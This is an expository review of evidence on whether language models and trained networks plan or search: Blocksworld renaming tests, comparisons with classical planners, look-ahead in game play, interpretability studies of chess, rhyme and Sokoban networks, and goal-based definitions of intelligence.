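In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early reasoning model. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week on the same 600 problems. The table gives the percentage each model solved. The prompts for GPT-3 and GPT-4 included one solved example, and those for o1-preview included none.

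| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

Renaming still lowered o1-preview's score by a large amount, so the model also used the familiar words. But it solved more than half of the problems renamed with misleading words, whereas GPT-4 had solved only 10 percent even when the researchers told it what the words stood for. In response, Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as a model seemingly trained to be an "approximate reasoner". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* also includes a puzzle about delivering packages, in which o1-preview's score fell from 94 to 52 percent when random strings replaced the names.

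The lowest score in the table probably exaggerates the effect of names, because when the researchers used random strings, they also switched from plain English to the formal language that classical planners use. Even with ordinary names, GPT-4 solved 12.5 percent of problems in that language, compared with 34.3 percent in plain English.

o1-preview also struggled with larger problems, solving only 23.6 percent of 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed at least 20 steps. A constant error rate per step doesn't explain this, because it would have left about 64 percent of 40-step plans correct even if every small problem had needed only two steps. Each step may become harder when there are more blocks to track. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspect that o1-preview had a limit on how much it could write before answering.

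They then made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 percent as impossible but wrote a full plan, which could not work, for 54 percent. Approximate retrieval would produce this mistake, because a text that contains a planning problem usually includes a solution. A planner that had gone through the possibilities would have found that none worked.

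### Newer models against classical planners

Later models did far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared them with classical planners on 45 newly generated problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, and some plans run to more than a thousand steps. The models received the formal rules, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt at each problem and no outside tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. Any plan that worked counted, whatever its length. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp have since extended the study to newer models.

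| Solver | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than it did, which is a small lead when each had a single attempt, and they did well on different kinds of problems. Gemini solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats.

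Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6 percent of its successes when random strings replaced the names, while GPT-5 lost 26 percent and DeepSeek-R1 41 percent. In its chain of thought, Gemini still consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but it never identified the other four. Renaming cut its successes by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success on renamed problems came from recognising old puzzles, the drop should have been larger in the domains it did not recognise.

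The model also wrote much more when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). It seems to have made up for the missing cues with extra work. Pure recall would not obviously need more text for strange names, though a model might use the extra text to translate the problem into familiar terms.

Corrêa and colleagues found that in Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau describe this simple method, which reaches any possible goal without comparing alternatives. A model can recall the method, but it still has to work out which block to remove next, because nobody has written down a plan for the particular arrangement of several hundred blocks it was given. A correct plan of a thousand steps is therefore strong evidence that the model didn't simply retrieve the plan,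 but weak evidence that it searched among alternatives.

### Whether the plans are the shortest

A solver that compares plans should often find a shorter one than a solver that follows a wasteful procedure. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems for which they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. In their main series, the model had to build one tower out of goal blocks, each buried in a different tower. The number of goal blocks rose from 4 to 220. The shortest plan has this many actions:

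C = 2 × (total number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. Moving each goal block except the lowest into place also takes two. If three goal blocks have four, two and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues write that the model stays at this limit with "near-perfect precision", and they show shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. Overall, though, the model solved about 58 percent of the problems in this series and found a shortest plan for 21 percent.

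A standard classical planner, LAMA, began to fail at about 25 goal blocks. Another, which guarantees shortest plans, solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit. But general planners don't exploit the structure of these problems. The goal blocks are in separate towers, so none obstructs another, and the overlapping deadlocks that make shortest plans hard to find never arise. An agent that digs out each goal block and stacks it in order always gets a shortest plan, without comparing alternatives.

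In a harder series, each tower held two goal blocks. Gemini still solved about 58 percent of the problems, but it found a shortest plan for only 10 percent, and its working plans were typically 25 to 35 percent too long. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini has learned the best strategy for the simpler problems and uses a less efficient one when that strategy stops working. This is consistent with applying a known procedure, since comparing complete plans should have eliminated at least some of the unnecessary steps.

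The amount of text Gemini wrote before answering is also consistent with following a procedure. Gemini used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. Search usually takes more work per step as problems grow, because there are more alternatives to compare, while following a procedure takes about the same amount at every step. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model simulates the moves one after another, but they can't rule out that it just repeats a pattern, because Google shows only a summary of the model's chain of thought. For the same reason, Gemini may have recognised more of Corrêa and colleagues' disguised puzzles than the visible text showed.

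Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as graphs, with nodes and links in place of blocks and towers. The model began to fail at a smaller size, about 90 goal blocks, but it still found shortest plans. In a series where the problems grew in every way at once, it solved some graph problems larger than any it had solved with blocks. Whatever procedure it used did not depend on the vocabulary of Blocksworld.

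### Look-ahead that does not affect the move

In games, a reasoning model's text often looks much more like search. The model names a possible move, considers the opponent's reply and then its own next move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether this written look-ahead affects what the model does. They chose four-in-a-row partly because it is much rarer in training text than chess, and used the same version in which van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated how far ahead people plan.

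The researchers ran a tournament of 27 models and analysed 9,696 texts from the 14 whose full chain of thought they could read. Another language model turned each text into a tree of the moves it mentioned, and the researchers checked a sample against trees made by people. On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, compared with the four to six that van Opheusden and colleagues inferred for people. The methods differ because nobody can read a person's search tree directly.

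Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves, looking further ahead made no measurable difference. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two reasoning settings. At the higher setting it produced larger trees and won more games, which suggests that the written work itself helped.

To find out which parts of the tree mattered, the researchers compared rules for predicting the model's move. Each rule scores positions by counting features such as three pieces in a row. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming each player picks the best move. The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each possible first move.

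Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the model has written down a reply that would reduce it to −2. Move B leads to a position worth 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. Someone who uses the whole tree plays B, and someone who ignores the replies plays A. Chen and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two rules:

V = (1 − γ) × (score now) + γ × (score after the best reply)

γ ranges from 0, where the later positions count for nothing, to 1, where only they count. With γ at one half, A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 2.5. The researchers fitted γ to the models' real moves and got a value near zero for every model they could fit. Where the full-tree and myopic rules disagreed and one of them was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a model of deep search predicted people's moves better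 than a myopic one.

Chen and colleagues then edited the text three models had written and had the models choose again. When the researchers deleted the concluding paragraphs and everything about the chosen move, the models changed their move in 32, 39 and 60 percent of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects, the figures dropped to 4.1, 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Restoring the deeper look-ahead as well lowered them by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

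So the written text affects the choice of move, but the later moves it describes have little effect. However, the experiment could miss some look-ahead. A model may discover a threat by looking ahead and then mention it in a paragraph about the first move. Deleting the paragraphs about later moves would then change nothing, even though they had influenced the choice. The statistical result doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the scoring rule. A rule that counts three in a row as dangerous already contains the result of some look-ahead, since three in a row is dangerous only because of the moves that can follow.

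Even a purely myopic player does more than recognise the current position. It searches one step ahead by scoring where each of several moves leads and choosing between them. This is a limited way to choose means to a goal, and the first move of the three-block problem shows how it can go wrong.

### Following actions and surveying possibilities

Success on planning tasks may also combine abilities that improve at different rates. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,040 questions about planning problems in 13 domains. Some questions ask which actions are possible now, or what an action would change. Others ask what could ever become true, or which conditions must hold at some point in every successful plan. The researchers tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning.

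They then looked for the simplest statistical account of which model answered which question correctly. In their preferred account, a model has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and a question has a difficulty on each, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The function σ turns each difference into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 95 percent chance of getting the first part of a question right and a 10 percent chance of getting the second part right, it answers the whole question correctly 9.5 percent of the time. Raising the first chance to 99 percent increases that to only 9.9 percent.

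Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which is judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, from structural enumeration, which is working out what is reachable at all. Operational reasoning improved a great deal with larger models and with written reasoning, but structural enumeration barely improved with either. With written reasoning, the model Qwen3.5-27B judged whether plans worked with 93 percent accuracy, but it correctly answered only 7 percent of questions about which actions could ever become possible. Giving models files to record the states they had visited did not help most of them.

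The evidence for exactly two abilities is moderate. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised the accuracy of predictions about unseen answers from 84.7 to 86.1 percent, and assuming four raised it slightly more. An experiment supports the distinction more directly. When the researchers gave Qwen a complete list of reachable states, its score on one type of reachability question rose from 57 to 70 percent. Its score fell to 35 percent when they asked it to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. Irrelevant text of the same length as the list had no effect.

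An agent needs operational reasoning to carry out a procedure such as unstacking everything and rebuilding. Structural enumeration is closer to what search requires. The results therefore fit the other signs that language models are better at following a method than at comparing possibilities. But a planner can find one route to its goal without knowing everything that is reachable. The models were also much smaller than the strongest available, and Huang and colleagues accept that larger models may differ.

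### Games without instructions

All these tests give the model the rules and the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player has to work out both by trying things and seeing what changes. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by language models and found that some models mistook an unknown game for Tetris or Breakout, which parts of the screen resembled. This is recognition in the narrow sense, and it shows why planning ability can be useless without the right goal. A model that treats the game as Breakout may choose effective means to a goal that the game does not reward.

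The best score at the release was 0.50 percent. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. ARC Prize verified these scores on games it does not fully publish, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But they may have trained on similar games and learned general habits, such as testing each control before deciding what the game is about.

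ARC Prize published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9 percent, using a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves, and it affects how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The 62.7 percent comes from the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and which ARC Prize uses for comparisons. The 99.9 percent comes from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps from earlier in the game.

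The higher score suggests that many of the model's failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had learned, but it does not mean that the model improved. Neither score shows whether the model compared possible moves or applied habits that had worked in other games.

### Names, training and written work

One reply to the renaming tests is that people would fail them too. Few people could solve a puzzle about feasting and succumbing as easily as one about blocks, but that wouldn't mean they can't plan. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the group's first study, reports that 39 of 50 people gave a working plan for an ordinary Blocksworld problem, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The test did not include renamed problems, so it can't show how far people's scores would fall.

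The reply is still partly right. Studdiford and Lupyan found that irrelevant details affect people's everyday predictions too, so a lower score after renaming does not prove that a system only recalls plans. It may work them out, but less accurately without familiar words. The reply is most plausible for models like o1-preview that kept much of their score. It is weak for GPT-4, which lost almost all of its score even when the researchers told it what the strange words meant.

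The choice of new names may also matter. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses 20 sets of names for the four actions. One set is "open", "close", "connect" and "disconnect", which suggests that some actions undo others, as stacking and unstacking do. Another consists of invented words such as "flixate" and "grample". A model that did well with one set and badly with another would be relying on the words, so testing many sets is more informative than testing one.

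Another explanation of the recent success is that companies have trained models on similar problems. Such training can produce a very narrow skill. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model that was trained to write plans, but not on renamed problems. It solved no renamed Blocksworld problems, and it tended to ignore the new rules and answer with the original actions. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, its score on different problems with ordinary names rose from 1 to about 20 percent. Kambhampati objects that such training turns planning into retrieval from memory, so a better score does not show that the model can plan.

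His objection is strong if the model has stored plans, but weaker if it has stored a method. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on renamed problems are hard to explain with stored plans, because the problems were new, the names were random and half of the domains went unrecognised. A stored method would explain them more easily, but the model would have to apply it to each new arrangement by predicting what every action changes.

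The model can make those predictions in its written work, so it isn't limited to what a single pass through a network can compute. The large gains came with models trained to write out their reasoning. When Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4 an example that tracked the state after every action, its score on ordinary problems rose only from 34.3 to 35.6 percent. So the model had to learn how to use written work, in addition to having space for it.

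The success therefore probably comes from both training and written work. A model learns methods from solved problems, and perhaps from rewards for its own successful attempts, then uses its chain of thought to apply them to new problems. This is more than approximate retrieval of plans, because the actions depend on predicted states that appear in no earlier text. But it can fall well short of search. In Blocksworld, the strongest models often follow a procedure that doesn't require comparing alternatives. In four-in-a-row, weaker models compare possible first moves but make little use of the replies they have written down.

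## Signs of planning inside trained networks

A network that answers in one pass produces no chain of thought to read. To find out whether it plans, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. The theorems about world models don't settle whether networks plan, so several groups have studied the activations of networks trained only to output the next move or word, to see whether they represent later moves or words and use them to choose the next one.

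### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as the move a chess network will play two turns later. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information.

A powerful probe might compute the answer itself from the network's record of the board. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and, for comparison, training the same probe on a network with random weights or on the board alone. Even with these precautions, a probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's later outputs, though the task requires no planning.

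*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a probe could read the next action of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. Larger probes did not do consistently better, so the probe was probably not computing the route on its own. Still, the model's choice of action might not have depended on the information the probe read.

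An intervention changes a network's activations and then lets the network continue running. Researchers can set some activations to zero, replace them with values from a different input, or push them towards another value, which is called steering. Probing can find activations that predict a network's behaviour without causing it, so researchers use interventions to test whether the behaviour depends on them. If erasing information about a later move from a chess network's activations makes its current move worse, the current move depended on that information. Because damage anywhere might make the move worse, researchers also make similar changes elsewhere for comparison.

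### Later moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network with its search switched off. The network had learned from searches run by an earlier Leela model. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to find where information about a move is stored.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations for a single square from the altered position into its run on the original.

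Copying in the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive of the other squares averaged a reduction of 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one component in the twelfth layer often helps carry the information from the third move's destination to the first move's. They set to zero a single number in that component, one of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. A probe could predict the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

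This is good evidence of look-ahead, though a sceptic could reply that the network has learned the whole combination, including h4, as one familiar pattern. Another experiment counts against the simplest version of this reply. When the researchers blocked information about what the piece could do from its new square after the third move, the correct first move became much less likely in 60 percent of the puzzles they tried. So the network seems to use the consequences of the later move as well as its location.

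The puzzles were unusual, however. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also studied only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares that line with alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that a Leela network considers several sequences of moves and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. This is closer to search, but in a search the results must also determine which move is played. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which a chess network finds the right move and then drops it. It concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead, so a network may look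 ahead correctly and still play a more familiar move.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

For language models, the best-known evidence comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and pick a rhyme only at the end.

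"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studies Claude 3.5 Haiku through a second, more interpretable model trained to stand in for parts of it. The second model breaks activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

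When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it ended the line with "habit" instead. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In the carrot poem, steering towards "green" worked only when applied at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison. The model therefore chose some of its words partly to suit the line's ending, which is a small example of fitting means to an end.

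The experiment does not show that the model compares the two candidates by working out a line for each and picking the better one. The sound of "grab it" may simply have activated both words, and the model may have used the more strongly activated one.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan its rhymes, or the method may have missed some of these features. The researchers estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

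### How planning grows with model size

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning and tested it on open models of several sizes. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to output that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that suit the later word. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is backward planning only if the representation also helps to produce the word "is" in between, which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without representing "Austin".

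The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to write "an" before the noun. Because "a" is more common in English, a model that has not yet selected the noun should usually write "a".

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" more than 80 percent of the time when it was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models still always wrote "a", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did somewhat better, and the largest was right more than 80 percent of the time. In a similar test, the models had to supply the next word after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smaller models could calculate that one dog remained, but they did not use the coming "1" to choose the verb before it, and produced sentences like "there are 1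 dog".

In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not. This worked even for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. These models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded.

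The "accountant" features must work partly through other features that promote "a" or "an", rather than only promoting "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When the researchers changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed, so that only their direct influence remained, the effect was much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but Hanna and Ameisen consider it much less plausible that the model treats "is 1" this way in the sentence about dogs.

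Even so, the test shows anticipation only over a very short distance. Once a model has selected "accountant", it only has to apply a grammar rule to produce "an". It does not have to compare "an accountant" with other ways to finish the sentence.

### Seldom far ahead

Rhyming couplets require planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines to complete as couplets, and the largest of the five produced a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time. In most of the cases they examined, it did little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end, features that signal an approaching line ending became active, and the model then retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

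To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40 percent of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without this steering, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new sound. If the earlier words in the steered line led up to the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to finish. The model did equally well with both, so there was no sign of strong backward planning.

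The models showed hints of planning over shorter stretches of text. When the researchers steered a model towards a particular word in a simple story, it sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit, such as "in the night". Larger models did this more often, but still rarely.

These results differ from those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may be partly because the models are built differently. *What's the plan?* (2026) applies a related steering test to four families of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in steering experiments, most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep information about the rhyme at the last word of the first line, whereas in Claude it mattered at the line break. It concludes that whether a separate planning site forms depends on the model's particular size and architecture, and that good information about the rhyme is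 not enough to produce one.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model learns to predict each word of an existing text from the correct earlier words, even where it would have chosen worse ones, so it rarely has to continue from its own mistakes. Training by reward on the model's own output might create more pressure to plan. They also doubt that Qwen-3 has one general planning mechanism, since a model can learn to plan for "an" without learning to plan for couplets. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable than Qwen-3 and have often been trained by reward, so the Qwen-3 results are weak evidence of how far ahead they plan.

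### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies were trained to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. They run their three layers three times before each move and carry some activations over to the next move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the network would next enter it or push a box off it. They then built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. By default, the network takes the shorter way. In the network's last layer, the researchers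 added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the shorter way and its pattern for the required direction to squares at the start of the longer one. The network then took the longer path in 98.8 percent of cases and pushed the box along the longer route in 80.6 percent. With patterns from random probes, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on much harder levels. The table shows how well their probes read each of four quantities and how often changing that quantity changed the next action as intended. F1 measures how well the probes read a quantity. It falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

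| What the probe reads | Reading score | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but interventions based on it almost never work. The network may still use the information, because the probe may have picked out the wrong activations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the earlier probes gave weight to activity that merely accompanied the plan. They redirected the player in 53 percent of cases by changing the relevant activations directly, while interventions based on the earlier probe succeeded in 21 percent of cases on a similar but more lenient measure.

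The probe for box directions predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The plans decoded by the probe also improved if the network had time to process the board before moving. Six of these processing steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, with larger gains on harder levels. On levels the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

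The network also makes extra moves that give it more time to compute. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces the reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. When they trained networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking, the networks replaced many of the circling steps with waits.

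The benefit of extra time is hard to explain as recognition in the narrow sense, because the board stays the same while the plan improves. But improving one plan is different from comparing several, and in 2024 the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They could not find a value that it assigned to each plan, and the thinking time it needed did not match the number of positions a standard search program examined.

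### Routes that compete

The 2025 study of the Sokoban network found a mechanism that chooses between routes. The network has what Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels. Each channel represents a direction and holds one number for each square of the board. A high number means that a box on that square will move in that direction. The network's weights extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode where each push takes a box, so training by reward alone has produced part of a world model.

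If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its steps, so another route can take over. If two routes lead away from the same box in different directions, the more active one suppresses the other. Clearing the stored information from all 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

To test the competition, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Both were about equally active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut down the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network represents alternatives and selects one, but not that it selects by outcome, since both routes led to the target and a bias in the weights broke the tie.

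The erasing of blocked routes is better evidence on that point, because whether the network keeps a route depends on where the route leads. The network also tends to choose shorter routes, although it does not seem to store their lengths. A shorter route connects the box to the target sooner, so it gains strength before a longer one does. This crude comparison of outcomes decides what the network does. The Sokoban network therefore searches in a limited sense, with no separate planning component. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained.

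Evidence of comparison inside language models is less clear. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies a model that reasons in its activations instead of in words. On multiple-choice questions, the model first spread probability over several answers, then favoured one, and in 32 percent of cases later moved away from it. Making the wrong answers implausible shortened the first phase by 54 percent. The model seems to weigh alternatives, but these are answers to a question rather than actions compared by their consequences.

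Researchers have also described Coconut, another method for reasoning without words, as a tree search. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) objects that the original case study did not show the model needed this reasoning to solve the problem. It also cites a concurrent study in which models had to follow links between nodes. Those trained from scratch to reason this way explored many paths in parallel, but those that learned the method after ordinary training did not.

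## What follows for defining machine intelligence as achieving goals

William James's mark of mind was pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them. Several influential definitions of machine intelligence still require the pursuit of ends but allow any way of reaching them. Similarly, an engineer who needs a robot to pack boxes may not care whether it compares several ways of packing them or recognises a good one immediately.

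### Definitions by what a system achieves

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defines intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Computational" presumably excludes physical advantages such as strong legs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he relates intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

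Russell refers to expected success because an agent can also succeed by luck. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. For Legg and Hutter, saying yes is still the intelligent choice, because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

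Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare intelligence to an engine in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, they define intelligence as whatever does the work of prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (bringing about a particular outcome). By this standard, the stock market predicts share prices and the chess engine Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to define intelligence by internal parts, such as a module for learning or deliberation.

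Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate by searching. The searchless chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also does this, though less reliably, and the definition doesn't exclude it. A system that reached a wide range of goals by recognition alone would be intelligent according to Russell, Legg and Hutter, and Yudkowsky and Soares. If we use the word their way, we can't tell from the definition whether choosing effective means requires more than recognition, so we have to find out which systems can reach many goals.

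McCarthy's position is less clear. He defines intelligence by results, but he would think less of a program that got those results through an enormous search. He says there is not yet a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to people, because nobody can say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He also writes that "intelligence involves mechanisms", and that researchers have learned to make computers carry out only some of them. In his view, chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding. When a program needs far more computation than a person to play equally well, he concludes that its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently.

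### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter summarise many earlier definitions in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn this into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = sum over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on everything that has happened so far.
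- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward based on the same history. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so a change in what brings reward is a change of goal.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
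- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter choose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations.

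One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom in cycle k earns 2^(−k)/16. An agent that climbs in cycle k earns nothing then, but slides down in the next cycle and earns 2^(−(k+1)). Always resting earns 1/16 in total, while climbing whenever possible earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. Legg and Hutter use the slide to explain why an agent that looks two steps ahead will generally score higher than one that considers only the next reward. But a program whose only rule is "climb" also earns 1/3 here. The agent that looks ahead outscores this program only in other environments, where climbing is useless.

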